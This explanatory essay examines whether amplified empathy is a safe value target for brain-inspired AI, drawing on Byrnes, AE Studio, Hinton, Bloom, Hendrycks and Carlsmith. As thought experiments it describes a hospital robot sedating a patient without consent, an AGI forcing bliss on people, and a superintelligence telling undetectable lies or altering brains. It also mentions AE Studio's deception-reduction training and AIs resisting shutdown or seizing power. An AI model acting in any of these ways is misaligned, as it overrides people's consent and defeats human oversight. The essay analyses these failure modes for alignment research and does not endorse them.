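# Is amplified empathy a safe value target for brain-inspired AI?

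## The proposal and the different things called empathy

Empathy is the capacity to understand or share what another being feels. Psychologists treat it as one source of human kindness, and some AI researchers think it could help make AI safe. Most people, they reason, sometimes care about others who can do nothing for them in return. If this caring comes from identifiable mechanisms in the brain, engineers could in principle build similar mechanisms into an AI, which might then care about people too. Engineers could also make these mechanisms stronger, giving the AI more empathy than any person has ever had, and it is easy to assume that more would be better.

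The proposal belongs to AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what their designers intend. Designers can give a system rules or correct its behaviour case by case, but neither method covers situations that nobody foresaw. A motive might cover them, because someone who cares about a neighbour does not need a separate rule for every emergency the neighbour could have. Researchers call the motivation that designers try to give a system its value target, and the question is whether amplified empathy would be a safe one. This question arises most directly for brain-inspired AI, whose learning or motivation follows mechanisms of the brain. The human-level form of such a system, which nobody has built, is called brain-like AGI (artificial general intelligence).

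### One nurse, four states

Affective empathy is feeling something like the emotion one perceives in another person. A nurse shows it when she sees a patient in pain after an operation and winces, and her own stomach tightens. Cognitive empathy is working out what another person thinks or feels. The nurse shows it when she notices that the patient grips the bed rail and answers in single words, and concludes that his pain is worse than he admits and that he does not like to ask for more medication. Cognitive empathy requires no shared feeling or goodwill, and torturers and confidence tricksters need it too.

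Compassion, which psychologists also call empathic concern, is a warm concern for someone who is suffering, together with a wish to help. The nurse can feel it while she is calm, and a calm nurse may well be better at finding the right dose. Personal distress, or empathic distress, is her own discomfort at the sight of the patient's pain. She can relieve it either by treating him or by drawing the curtain and going to another bed.

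An observer who watched only the first few seconds could not tell which of these states the nurse was in, and people are often in several at once. But the states lead to different predictions about what she will do when leaving is easy, when the patient is rude, or when the ward holds thirty patients instead of one.

Neuroscientists associate these states with partly different brain systems. Affective empathy for pain is associated with activity in the anterior insula and the anterior cingulate cortex, which also respond when a person is in pain herself. Cognitive empathy is associated with the temporoparietal junction and the medial prefrontal cortex, which are active when people reason about other minds. Compassion is associated with regions involved in reward and attachment, including the ventral striatum and the orbitofrontal cortex. Personal distress has no comparable set of regions;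 it overlaps with affective empathy and adds bodily arousal. All these regions have other functions too, so a scan can't show for certain which state someone is in. Still, the associations give some reason to think that a person can have one state without another. Psychopathy gives further reason, since people with the condition often read others accurately but care very little about them.

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who became an AI safety researcher, makes a further distinction in *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, a chapter he revised in 2025. Seeing a man punched in the stomach sets off a faint, involuntary version of the observer's own cringe within a fraction of a second. Byrnes calls this a "transient empathetic simulation" and thinks it underlies cruelty as much as kindness. Envy requires a quick reading of someone else's happiness, and schadenfreude of someone else's misery.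 Ordinary affective empathy, on his account, begins when the simulation is strong and lasting enough to take over the observer's own feelings. The observer dislikes what he now feels, so he wants either to help the sufferer or to shut the sufferer out, as a nurse does by drawing the curtain. Byrnes nevertheless concludes that this sustained empathy "seems to be inevitably prosocial", which is hard to reconcile with the possibility of shutting the sufferer out.

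### Rewards, and a brain in two parts

In reinforcement learning, a program acts, receives a score from a reward function, and changes its behaviour to score higher. For a chess program, the reward function can be as simple as one point for a win and nothing for a loss, and the program learns whatever moves help it win. In *A new version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety” is out!* (2026), Byrnes illustrates the reward function's importance with MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind. If MuZero's reward is always zero, it will produce random outputs forever and "won't start fighting for justice".

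Byrnes holds that the brain works in a related way. In *Two subsystems*, another chapter of the same series, he divides it into a Learning Subsystem and a Steering Subsystem. The Learning Subsystem makes up more than 90 per cent of the brain and includes the cortex, hippocampus, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum. It starts with little useful content and builds a model of the world from experience. The Steering Subsystem consists mainly of the hypothalamus and brainstem, and genes largely determine how it works. It contains the innate drives, which are circuits that issue reward or punishment. One makes eating when hungry good, another makes pain bad, and there are perhaps dozens more.

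Desires come from the two parts together. When a thought or event comes just before a reward, the learner starts to want it for its own sake. *Social drives 1* (Byrnes, 2025) gives a nap and world peace as examples. Byrnes adds that because brains never stop learning, a desire lasts only as long as rewards keep reinforcing it, a condition that matters for AI.

Social feelings are hard to explain in this picture. An essay on Byrnes's work in the magazine Asterisk describes a scientist who makes a mistake in front of an admired colleague and feels ashamed. The shame comes in large part from the steering part, yet the hypothalamus contains no concept of a colleague or of science. Byrnes proposes that predictors in the learning part learn which thoughts tend to precede which innate reactions. For example, a brainstem circuit reacts to a skittering shape, a predictor links the reaction to whatever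 the person was thinking about at the time, and later the word "spider" alone can trigger it. In the same way, seeing or imagining another person's pain could trigger a signal that the steering part can respond to with reward or punishment. Byrnes names two of the resulting reward streams Sympathy Reward, which depends on whether people we like seem happy, and Approval Reward, which depends on whether they seem to think well of us.

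Experiments on rodents give the general picture some support. Researchers have found small groups of cells in the hypothalamus that control parenting, aggression and the search for company after isolation. The particular circuit that Byrnes proposes for compassion has less support. The essay in Asterisk, though sympathetic to him, calls the theory "far from validated in its details", and Byrnes writes in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024) that he is less confident about specific instincts than about the overall division. Much of the argument about amplified empathy does not depend on the anatomy, however, because any AI that learns by reinforcement has a reward function, which its designers choose, and a part that learns from it.

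One way to amplify empathy is to give it more weight in the reward. Suppose a hospital robot's reward is the value of the work it completes plus *w* times its estimate of the patients' comfort. Raising *w* makes the estimated comfort count for more relative to the work. The patients' actual comfort affects the reward only through the robot's estimate. Researchers can also amplify an empathic mechanism by training, by stimulating a brain, or by changing a language model's internal activity directly.

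### Who proposes what

Byrnes wants to understand human social drives before deciding what to build. His *Intro to brain-like AGI safety 12: Two paths forward* contrasts two routes to a safe brain-like AGI. In the first, designers decide what the system should try to do and engineer that goal more or less directly. In the second, they reverse-engineer the drives behind human kindness, edit them and install the result, and they are confident in the system because they know where its goals came from. The editing is essential to the second route. Byrnes thinks that the circuits behind compassion and schadenfreude are separable, so designers could turn schadenfreude down to zero and compassion up, "possibly beyond the human distribution". He expects side effects, thinks there may be ways around them, and calls the situation "a bit of a mess".

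Byrnes is blunter in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), warning against "slavishly copying" human instincts into machines. An AGI would not grow up in a human body, in a human culture or at human speed, so the same drives might produce different behaviour. People also have drives that nobody should want in a machine, such as bloodlust and status-seeking. Byrnes does not recommend sympathy on its own as a value target; he tentatively favours an AGI that takes pride in finding out the truth and sharing it. All of this assumes that AGI will resemble the brain. Byrnes doubts that large language models can become AGI, and the Asterisk essay grants that if he is wrong, his model has little relevance to AI safety.

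Yi Zeng's group at the Chinese Academy of Sciences puts more trust in empathy itself. In *Building Altruistic and Moral AI Agent with Brain-inspired Emotional Empathy Mechanisms* (2024), Zhao, Feng and colleagues, including Zeng, argue that external principles and rules cannot give an AI stable behaviour in new situations, and they want its altruism to be intrinsic. "Emotional empathy" is their term for affective empathy, and their model imitates neural circuits in which perceiving another's emotion partly re-creates it in the observer. The shared emotion then affects a simulated release of dopamine, a brain chemical involved in reward learning, and this motivates the agent to relieve the other's distress. The group has tried the model in small simulated worlds and with robots, and reports that agents with more empathy have stronger altruistic preferences.

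AE Studio, an American software company with an alignment research team, bases its proposal on one finding from the science of empathy. People who have made extraordinary sacrifices for strangers, such as giving a kidney, show more overlap than others between the brain's responses to their own experience and to someone else's, and people with psychopathic traits show less. *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* (Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues, 2024) turns this finding into a training procedure. The team runs a model once on an input that refers to the model and once on an input that refers to someone else, records the internal activity at a chosen layer, and adjusts the model to shrink the mean squared difference between the two records. Self-other overlap here means similarity between representations, which need not involve any feeling or any wish to help.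 The team wants models to deceive less, a narrower aim than making them kind. It reports large reductions in deception in a test scenario and makes no claim about all forms of deception or about real deployments.

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in physics for early work on neural networks, has brought the general idea to its widest audience. In August 2025 he told a conference in Las Vegas that AI needs "maternal instincts", as Rogelberg (2025) reported for Fortune in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*. Contemporary Quotations' *Hinton and AI* quotes him putting it more bluntly: "If it's not going to parent me, it's going to replace me." According to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts*, he argued that people will not be able to keep a smarter machine subservient and should look instead to how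 a baby guides its more intelligent mother.

In September 2026, *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) quoted Hinton as saying that the main concern of present systems is "not our well-being" and that they pursue whatever goal people give them. In October he spoke at the Starmus festival in Tenerife, and the Spanish news agency EFE, in ABC Color's *¿Y si el futuro de la IA es ser como una madre* (2026), repeated the comparison between a tiger cub that may grow up to eat its owners and a mother programmed to care for a helpless baby. This time Hinton also questioned whether a protective drive would last in systems that can change their own code, according to EconoTimes' *2024 Nobel Laureate Geoffrey Hinton Says Future AI Must Protect People* (2026).

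Hinton's precedent supports less than it seems to. A mother's care is strong and durable, as Hinton needs, but it is for her own child, and nobody expects her to care equally about a neighbour's baby. Hinton has also offered more of a precedent than a design. The Asterisk essay suggests that Byrnes's framework could turn the maternal idea into a research programme, "if still a speculative one".

In *Cross Fertilizing Empathy from Brain to Machine as a Value Alignment Strategy*, Gonier, Adduci and LoCascio (2021) make a broader case for empathy and write that "All machines by default are psychopaths". They imagine an AI that calculates a 60 per cent chance of human extinction if the population keeps growing at its current rate, and so releases a virus that everyone will catch and that sterilises half of them. Gonier and colleagues expect that most people would recoil because they would think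 of the effect on themselves, their loved ones and their society, "likely in that order". The example shows why someone might want more than cold calculation in a machine, but the order also shows what is wrong with human empathy as a guide to policy, since it puts ourselves and those close to us first. They suggest measuring progress with a kind of "empathetic Turing test", which would compare machines with people in their capacity to empathise, though a callous system with good cognitive empathy might pass it.

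Other advocates choose compassion as the target. Compassion by definition includes a wish to help, and many accounts of it also include a recognition that all beings can suffer. Researchers who study it tend to be wary of both distress and favouritism. In theory, it is the best choice of the four states. But the definition doesn't explain how to engineer the wish to help without the other things that accompany it in people. Some of these advocates also hold that compassion needs an emotional component, which makes affective empathy part of the target again.

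The proposals differ in how closely they would copy the human original. Zeng's group and Gonier and colleagues would copy it most closely, while Byrnes would modify it heavily. None of these proponents explicitly argues for making empathy as strong as possible, but several of the proposals lean that way. AE Studio's procedure pushes a difference towards zero, with no stopping point set at a human level. Hinton's proposal needs a drive strong enough to restrain a being far more capable than the people in its care. Once a group finds that more empathy goes with more altruism, the natural next experiment is to increase empathy further.

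### What has to be true

The hope that an AI with amplified empathy would treat people well depends on five claims, and good evidence for one may be irrelevant to the others.

1. Engineers can build the mechanism. Byrnes lists what a brain-like AGI would need in his *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*: concepts that correspond to human emotions, with labels that make them legible outside the learned model; a habit of using those concepts when it attends to a person; and rewards that they then trigger. He thinks a comprehensive model of human emotions would help with the labelling, and he does not know how to get one soon. An AI that writes sympathetic sentences has not met these conditions.

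2. The mechanism causes helping. Kind people may score high on empathy questionnaires because kindness and empathy both come from something else, such as upbringing. The better test is to change someone's empathy and see whether the helping changes with it.

3. The help goes where people need it most. Byrnes worries about the moral circle, the set of beings whose welfare an agent takes into account. An AGI might leave people out of it, much as people leave out bacteria, or might let teddy bears in and spend resources on them that people needed. Even inside the circle, one visible sufferer could draw help away from a thousand unseen ones.

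4. The agent does not escape the discomfort some other way. Looking away is such an effective cure for shared pain that Byrnes, in *Social drives 1*, finds it more puzzling that anyone ever does pay attention to a suffering friend. A machine might have more ways of looking away than a nurse has, especially if it can alter its own perception.

5. All of this holds when the drive is strong and the agent powerful. In *Two paths forward* Byrnes separates an easy safety argument from a hard one. The easy argument is that the AGI lies within the human range in every respect, so that whatever is true of people is true of it. The hard argument needs a detailed understanding of how drives and experience combine to form human morals, and nobody has that yet. Amplification beyond the human range gives up the easy argument on purpose. Power is a separate worry, since some human decency may rest on a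 slim chance of getting caught, and a vastly superior AI might face no such chance.

The claims also interact. Increasing the nurse's discomfort at her patient's pain strengthens her reason to treat him and her reason to leave the room by the same amount. What she does then depends on which is easier and on what else she cares about.

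## What theory predicts when an empathic reward is made stronger

Steven Byrnes has tried to explain in detail what determines whether the nurse treats her patient or leaves the room. He admits in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* that much of his account is conjecture, but it is specific enough to predict what a stronger empathic reward would do. Several of these predictions count against the assumption that a stronger reward is better.

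### The compassion/spite circuit

Byrnes proposes that one small circuit in the hypothalamus and brainstem produces both compassion and spite. When the nurse sees or merely thinks of her patient, the circuit's innate detectors for faces, voices and ways of moving switch on a signal that means roughly "this is about another person". For a fraction of a second, the signal turns her attention away from the state of her own body, so any feeling her cortex represents at that moment is more likely to be the patient's than her own. A predictor that learned from her own pains and pleasures responds to that feeling, and this response gives the steering part of her brain evidence that someone else is suffering.

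What this evidence does to her depends on two further quantities. One is a friend-or-enemy setting. If it is positive, the patient's suffering feels bad to her and his relief feels good. If it is negative, the signs flip and his suffering becomes pleasant. The other is arousal, a momentary jump in bodily alertness that tracks how much seems to be at stake. Byrnes gives the example of a neighbour and a boss, both of whom he regards warmly. He reacts more strongly to the boss's mood, because more depends on it. In simplified form:

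reward = friend-or-enemy setting × arousal × how pleased the other person seems

When a patient is in pain, the last number is negative, so the nurse feels punishment if the patient is a friend and reward if he is an enemy.

In *Social drives 1*, Byrnes divides the circuit's output into four streams. Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward concern friends. The other two concern enemies: Schadenfreude Reward comes from an enemy's suffering, and Provocation Reward makes people want to pick fights with their enemies. Byrnes argues that Approval Reward needs no separate machinery, because the circuit fires most strongly when somebody makes eye contact with us or says hello, and at such moments that person is nearly always thinking about us.

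Amplifying the circuit could therefore mean several things. Increasing the arousal term would strengthen all four streams, including spite. Byrnes's plan to leave spite out of an AGI solves that problem only if engineers can separate the streams cleanly.

The balance between sympathy and the wish for approval is harder to control, because it depends on experience. Byrnes imagines a woman, Phoebe, who hardly notices a voice across the room but reacts strongly to eye contact. Her circuit fires mostly when people are thinking about her, so she comes to want admiration more than she wants others to be well. Two AGIs with the same circuit at the same strength could come to differ in the same way. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes expects that watching videos of people could give an AGI Sympathy Reward but not Approval Reward, which requires live people who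 react to the AGI.

Very high arousal may also feel bad in itself, which is how Byrnes explains the experience of being overwhelmed. He tentatively suggests that this is why some autistic people avoid eye contact. If he is right, an agent with a very strong circuit would find meeting suffering people unpleasant because of both the suffering and the intensity of the arousal, and would have more reason to avoid them.

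### Whether empathy comes for free

None of this machinery would be necessary if empathy arose by itself. Beren Millidge, who works on neuroscience and machine learning, argued in *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models* (2023) that it does. Byrnes quotes him at length in *Against empathy-by-default* and disagrees.

Millidge argues that any learning brain must learn a reward model, because rewards are few and simple while situations vary endlessly. The reward model estimates how good a new situation will be from its similarity to earlier ones. A good model of the world represents "I am eating" and "she is eating" in much the same way, because much about eating is the same whoever does it. A reward model that generalises smoothly will therefore assign some value to her eating too. Although this is an error, since her meal doesn't feed the observer, Millidge regards it as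 a basic form of empathy. Evolution could later extend it, or restrict it to exclude rivals and members of other groups.

Byrnes replies by comparing tofu and feta, which look alike and are both eaten with a fork. Liking tofu doesn't make anyone like feta, and one bite is enough for the reward model to learn the difference. A person's own dinner and her friend's dinner differ at least as much, since only her own fills her stomach, so the reward model will learn to separate those too. Byrnes grants that a baby who loves hugs may briefly enjoy seeing someone else hugged, but the reward model soon learns the difference because the sight brings no touch. He also grants that the brain's representations of self and other overlap for life, and denies only that this overlap, by itself, gives anyone a lasting motive.

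One commenter on the essay suggested that learning might have nothing to correct where people depend on one another. A small child does better when its parents are well, so their wellbeing predicts its own. Byrnes answered that people drop such lessons when their circumstances change. Driving was forbidden and dangerous for him throughout his childhood, he said, but he drove without hesitation once he was old enough.

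*The Preference Fulfillment Hypothesis* takes a position between the two. People simulate one another all the time in order to cooperate, even to decide who takes which end of a table. On this view, kindness requires one small addition to this machinery, a component that values the simulated person getting what they want. AI systems that follow instructions well would already have most of the rest, but someone would still have to add that component.

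Byrnes makes the stronger case about pure spillover, at least for an agent that never stops learning. But his own theory faces a similar difficulty. It seems to predict that someone who sees a large spider and shuts her eyes will feel better at once and learn that shutting her eyes solves the problem. Byrnes explains in *Social drives 1* why this doesn't happen. Generalisation occurs before the reward as well as after it, so merely believing a spider is near triggers real punishment, and there is no error for learning to correct. Sympathy for an absent friend would persist for the same reason.

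What engineers should strengthen depends on whether Millidge or Byrnes is right. Marc Carauleanu's team at AE Studio trains models to represent themselves and others alike, and Byrnes says Carauleanu seems to share Millidge's view. If Byrnes is right, training for more overlap would not give a continually learning agent a lasting motive, because later learning would remove any spillover the overlap produced. A language model whose weights stay fixed after training is different because it does no later learning that could remove the spillover.

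### Five ways for sympathy to fail

Byrnes lists five ways Sympathy Reward can fail to respond to suffering, even if designers build it and it lasts. All five could occur on a hospital ward. A nurse who is not thinking about a patient feels nothing for him. She may look only at his wound, or begin to think of him as an automaton, and so not see him as a person. She may see him as an enemy because he insulted her. He may seem unimportant to her, which weakens her sympathy without removing it. Or he may seem comfortable when he is not, and the circuit responds only to how he seems.

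Byrnes argues that Sympathy Reward gives people a motive to make these seemingly innocent mistakes. It punishes the nurse for as long as she perceives suffering, so anything that ends the perception also ends the punishment. Her thoughts will tend to drift towards whatever brings relief, such as the thought that he is exaggerating, that he brought it on himself, or that he is probably asleep by now. She doesn't have to decide to think this way. Byrnes believes that people use all five methods in practice, and that looking away is the easiest.

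He explains why anyone stays with a suffering friend partly by Approval Reward, since it is pleasant to imagine oneself as obviously compassionate. Anxiety also draws attention back to its cause, and love and a general interest in other people keep us near them when they are unhappy. Most of these influences come from outside Sympathy Reward. Amplifying Sympathy Reward alone would therefore strengthen the motive to look away without strengthening most of what keeps people looking. Studies of burnout among carers can partly test this prediction.

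An agent with strong sympathy may also help badly. It may give people what it would want in their place. It may comfort one person at another's expense, or relieve someone's distress now in a way that harms them later. Anyone who can display misery convincingly gains some control over the agent, and stronger sympathy gives them more. Better lie detection would not fully solve this, since Byrnes points out that people also have an incentive to make themselves really feel whatever emotions get results.

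### Forced bliss and the pull of approval

An agent that looks away from people at least leaves them alone. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes makes a more alarming prediction about an agent that pays attention. Sympathy Reward roughly produces a desire for people to feel more pleasure and less displeasure, regardless of what they want. A very powerful AI with no other motive might strap everyone to tables on heroin drips, or kill everyone and fill the universe with "hedonium", matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. Byrnes does not think this is the worst possible future, but he rejects it and expects nearly everyone else to do the same.

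People feel weaker versions of the same pull. *Social drives 1* mentions the temptation to put an unhappy friend into an Experience Machine, an imaginary device that supplies pleasant experiences, or to slip a perfect antidepressant into her drink. Someone may want to end a friend's struggle even though she finds meaning in it. Byrnes counts last century's lobotomies among the results of this pull.

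Most people resist these temptations, which Byrnes attributes to Approval Reward. He argues that the wish to be well thought of produces pride, a self-image, respect for what others want and a habit of following social norms. These motives concern one's own conduct as well as outcomes. A nurse who takes pride in her honesty won't secretly drug a patient, even if she is sure it would make him happier.

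Approval is an uneven corrective, however. Byrnes discusses what the blogger Jai called the Copenhagen Interpretation of Ethics, in which people who partly solve a problem attract more blame than people who never went near it. Byrnes's explanation is that we judge how much people care by how they act around suffering. Someone who calmly helps a little and then leaves looks cold, while someone who sobs on live television that she lacks the strength to do more earns credit. An AI that learned from such approval might come to prefer showing distress to helping effectively.

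Designers could instead change what the agent cares about. *The Preference Fulfillment Hypothesis* describes a person whose friend collects dolls. He has no interest in dolls, but he is glad when she finds a new one because he knows she wants it. An agent with this motive has no reason to put her in an Experience Machine she would refuse. It could still misjudge what she wants, and it would face hard cases such as young children, whose wishes adults sometimes have good reason to override. The essay also warns that such an AI might attach itself to the preferences of one person or group and ignore everyone else's. A stronger drive to satisfy preferences also gives the agent more reason to replace them with ones that are easier to satisfy.

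Byrnes hopes that some strength of Sympathy Reward is workable. Making it arbitrarily strong results in forced bliss and making it arbitrarily weak does nothing, so some range in between should do something important without overriding every other motive. He concedes that this argument is not airtight and that nobody knows where the range lies.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a hospital robot attends a patient in pain. Its reward is *w* times the welfare it perceives in him, minus the cost of its action. It can do nothing, treat him, look away, or sedate him into a pleasant stupor without his consent.

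| Action | Perceived welfare | Cost | Reward | *w* = 0.5 | *w* = 1 | *w* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | −10 | 0 | −10*w* | −5 | −10 | −20 |
| Treat | −2 | 6 | −2*w* − 6 | −7 | −8 | −10 |
| Look away | 0 | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Sedate without consent | +5 | 2 | 5*w* − 2 | 0.5 | 3 | 8 |

If the robot could only treat the patient or do nothing, amplification would work as its advocates hope. The robot prefers treatment when −2*w* − 6 is greater than −10*w*, which means *w* must exceed 0.75. Raising *w* from 0.5 to 1 would therefore make it treat the man instead of leaving him in pain.

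With all four actions available, treatment is never the best choice at any value of *w*. Sedation's lead over treatment is (5*w* − 2) − (−2*w* − 6), or 7*w* + 4. Looking away leads treatment by −1 − (−2*w* − 6), or 2*w* + 5. Both leads are positive at *w* = 0 and grow with *w*. The lead for looking away grows because treatment leaves some pain that the robot still perceives, and the lead for sedation grows also because sedation makes the patient seem happy. As its empathy is turned up, the robot does nothing while *w* is below 0.1, looks away between 0.1 and 0.2, and resorts to coercion above 0.2, sedating the patient.

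Now suppose that designers make it impossible for the robot to look away and add a penalty of 15 for overriding consent, which plays the role Byrnes gives to Approval Reward. Sedation then yields 5*w* − 17. Treatment beats inaction when *w* is above 0.75 and beats sedation when *w* is below 11/7, or about 1.57, so the robot treats its patient between those values. Both safeguards are necessary, because at every *w* treatment loses to looking away if designers only add the penalty, and to sedation if they only block looking away.

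A fixed penalty also stops working if *w* keeps rising. It has to exceed 7*w* + 4 for treatment to score higher than sedation, so a robot with *w* at 10 would need a penalty above 74. But if the penalty grew with *w*, say at 15*w*, treatment would be best at every *w* above 0.75. This could happen on Byrnes's theory, because one circuit generates both sympathy and the wish for approval, and greater arousal would amplify both. The ratio between the motives would then matter more than the strength of either. Phoebe's case suggests that designers could not assume the ratio would be right.

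### Whether the balance survives great power

The robot's penalty applies whether or not anyone finds out. Byrnes is unsure whether the human equivalent does, and he argues both the pessimistic and optimistic sides in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*.

The pessimist notes that when Byrnes is tempted to say something false, he imagines being caught and feeling ashamed, which keeps him honest. The pessimist argues that a superintelligence could devise lies nobody would ever detect, so it would not imagine being caught and nothing would restrain it. If it wanted admiration, it could get far more by altering human brains than by behaving well. On this view, Approval Reward produces cooperation only among people of roughly equal power, who can catch and shame one another.

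The optimist answers that people can feel pride without a real audience. They care how they would look to Jesus or to a cartoon character, and this gives them no motive to brainwash the cartoon character, who does not exist. Byrnes also notices that he worries about lying even to people who would not much mind, but hardly minds annoying people with an opinion he is sure of. Fear of being caught cannot explain both. He concludes that some motives of this kind can withstand extreme differences in power, but "only in a certain kind of setup".

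There is little historical evidence on either side. The optimist cites Lee Kuan Yew, who had great power in Singapore for thirty years and, in Byrnes's opinion, stayed fairly sane and humble. The pessimist replies that people tend to behave badly or irrationally when they have unchecked power or no social contact. Lee is only one politician, and he never had absolute power, so his example is weak evidence about a machine that might have it.

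The balance could also erode slowly. An AGI that wanted universal bliss but also respected social norms might gradually shift those norms until they allowed it to pursue that goal. AI safety researchers call the general problem the nearest unblocked strategy, in which an agent blocked from one route to its goal takes the most similar route still open. The optimist replies that an agent with real respect for norms and enough foresight would notice what it was doing and object. Byrnes no longer sees slow erosion as a reason to think the approach is hopeless, but still considers it a possible failure that depends on getting the balance right.

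He has no solution to a related problem, which he calls the visceral reaction updating dilemma. An AGI's gut reactions must be learned from labelled examples of good and bad. If it keeps learning from new examples, new technology will eventually create situations in which the labels no longer match what the designers meant. If it stops learning, its old reactions will lose their original meaning as its understanding of the world changes. A value of *w* that worked in testing could therefore fail later, even if no one changed it.

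### Bloom's case against empathy

The danger so far has been that a strongly empathic agent may choose something other than help. The psychologist Paul Bloom criticizes the help that empathy motivates. In *Against Empathy* (2016), he argues that feeling what others feel is a poor guide to what we ought to do, and he recommends compassion combined with careful reasoning about costs and benefits. He objects to affective empathy, not to cognitive empathy or concern for others.

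Bloom compares empathy to a spotlight because it focuses on one person, usually someone near, attractive or similar to ourselves, and leaves out everyone else. It is also insensitive to the number of people affected, as experiments on identified victims seem to confirm. In one of his examples, a faulty vaccine makes a child gravely ill, and everyone who hears her story wants the vaccination programme stopped. Stopping it would cause the deaths of other children, but nobody can empathise with them because nobody can know who they would have been. He adds that empathy for victims can lead to cruelty, since people who share a victim's pain may support savage retaliation against whoever caused it.

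In *Social drives 1*, Byrnes takes the main truth in Bloom's book to be that someone too eager to make one person feel better will sacrifice other good things to do it. His theory gives no reason to expect that amplifying empathy would help. In the worked example, *w* multiplies the welfare the robot perceives, so raising *w* makes the robot put more effort into the patient in front of it and none into patients it has not noticed.

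Jamil Zaki, a psychologist at Stanford, thinks these limits are less fixed than Bloom does. He holds that people avoid empathy when it threatens to be painful or expensive, and seek it when they want to be close to someone or to think well of themselves. In *The War for Kindness* (2019) he argues that people can therefore extend their empathy through practice and better social norms. The psychologists Daryl Cameron, Michael Inzlicht and William Cunningham similarly argue that indifference to large numbers of victims is partly a choice not to feel something overwhelming. Other critics say that people need a motive to act on Bloom's weighing of harms and benefits, and that empathy often supplies one. Bloom answers that compassion can supply the motive without any shared pain.

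Byrnes, like Zaki, thinks that people constantly decide, without noticing, whether to empathise with someone or shut him out, and that they choose whichever feels better. This is encouraging for a person who wants to become kinder, but less so for an engineer. If the limits of empathy depend on an agent's other motives, designers have to get those motives right as well, and more painful empathy gives the agent a stronger reason to restrict its empathy.

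### The moral circle

An agent can't divide its care well unless the right beings trigger its empathy in the first place. Byrnes thinks that human sympathy depends on innate detectors for faces, gaits, speech and soft touch. These reliably respond to family members but not to bacteria. For beings between those extremes, sympathy varies between people and cultures, and a person's own sympathies can change. Someone who regards bees as little automatons may start to care about them after reading an article, or after his friends start to care.

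Designers of an AGI would have to supply the detectors. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes leans towards tuning them to people and not to animals. The AGI would then treat animals as well as people want them to be treated, which he thinks is fairly well "when it's costless". But much of the suffering that people impose on animals, as in cheap meat production, would be expensive to prevent, so it falls outside that condition.

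The circle of sympathy can also be too wide. Byrnes gives a more serious example than teddy bears in Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who became convinced in 2022 that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient and tried to help it. Byrnes thinks LaMDA did not warrant this sympathy. He takes no position on whether insects feel anything, but observes that if they don't, campaigners for insect welfare are wasting time and money. Where the circle should end depends on which things can suffer, and in many cases nobody knows whether they can.

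Amplifying empathy makes errors in either direction more harmful. A robot that mistakes a doll for a patient wastes a minute if its sympathy is slight, but if its sympathy is overwhelming, it may leave a real patient waiting while it comforts the doll.

### Compassion for AIs

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argues in *Suicidal Compassion* (AI Frontiers, September 2026) that even a moral circle containing only beings with feelings could be dangerous. He criticizes total utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the greatest sum of wellbeing across all sentient beings, with no special weight given to humans. If AIs turn out to be sentient, their wellbeing counts too. They might feel far more pleasure than people do from the same amount of energy and exist in far greater numbers, in which case giving them nearly everything would produce the greatest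 sum.

Philosophers have long objected to utilitarianism by imagining a "utility monster" that turns resources into pleasure more efficiently than anyone else. Hendrycks thinks AIs could become real utility monsters. He cites a paper by Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom that describes a compromise in which such beings receive 99.99 per cent of resources and humans receive 0.01 per cent. In his view, the compromise shows utilitarian priorities, and nobody could control the outcome precisely enough to guarantee the human share. He believes that people with utilitarian sympathies have great influence at AI companies, and that some of them might accept a risk of human extinction for the sake of blissful AIs. He recommends Eigenism instead, a theory that weights each individual's concern for another by how closely the two are connected.

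Hendrycks's argument is about people's beliefs, but it also applies to a reward inside a machine. Suppose the hospital robot's reward covered the welfare of every being in its circle, including AIs. Raising *w* would multiply the weight on patients' and AIs' welfare by the same factor. This would not protect the patients if the AIs were easier to satisfy, and it would make the robot more likely to give up everything else for the AIs.

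Defenders of wide concern answered Hendrycks in the comments on *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA’s*, a post on the forum of the effective altruism movement, which he associates with utilitarianism. One commenter pointed out that a utilitarian can want humans to survive and stay in control, because AIs may feel nothing, suffer, or build a bad future. Even someone who wants AIs to flourish should want alignment solved first, since a misaligned superintelligence would pursue arbitrary goals rather than anyone's wellbeing. Another commenter objected that an unwelcome conclusion does not refute a principle, since impartiality would also have required slave owners to give up their slaves.

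One criticism of Eigenism is that if connection determines how much others matter, people might be entitled to favour their own sex or race. Hendrycks denies that the theory supports racism, but one critic read the paper on Eigenism as giving the family dog about three-quarters as much weight as all strangers from different cultures combined.

Hendrycks's conclusion rests on uncertain premises about what AIs can feel and how many there will be. The replies establish this, but they do not refute his conclusion if those premises turn out to be true. His remedy, however, restores the preference for those close to us that makes human empathy so unreliable a guide.

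### Safe motives that are not human

Forced bliss and the neglect of humans in favour of AIs both come from an agent that wants a certain outcome and has the power to bring it about. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith doubts that designers need to find the right outcome for an AI to want. He discusses this in the eighth essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, which he wrote shortly before joining Anthropic. The essay is a response to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that AIs built with current methods will have strange, inhuman drives that will lead to catastrophe.

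Carlsmith accepts that the drives may well be strange, and that an AI which pushed extremely hard for even slightly wrong long-term goals would leave a world of little value to humans. But he argues that designers can aim for something more modest, an AI that follows instructions and refuses to go rogue, where going rogue includes resisting shutdown and seizing power. The motives behind the refusal have to produce safe behaviour in the dangerous situations the AI actually meets, but they need not resemble human virtue. He compares this to image classifiers, which make some mistakes no person would make but are still reliable enough for many practical uses.

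The motives Carlsmith has in mind concern actions. An agent with a rule against lying won't tell a lie now, even if refusing will lead it to tell five later, whereas an agent that wanted to minimise lying would tell the one lie now. In his scheme, whether an AI goes rogue depends on how satisfied it is with the best permitted option, how averse it is to the methods of going rogue, how much it fears failing, and how much it wants the power it would gain.

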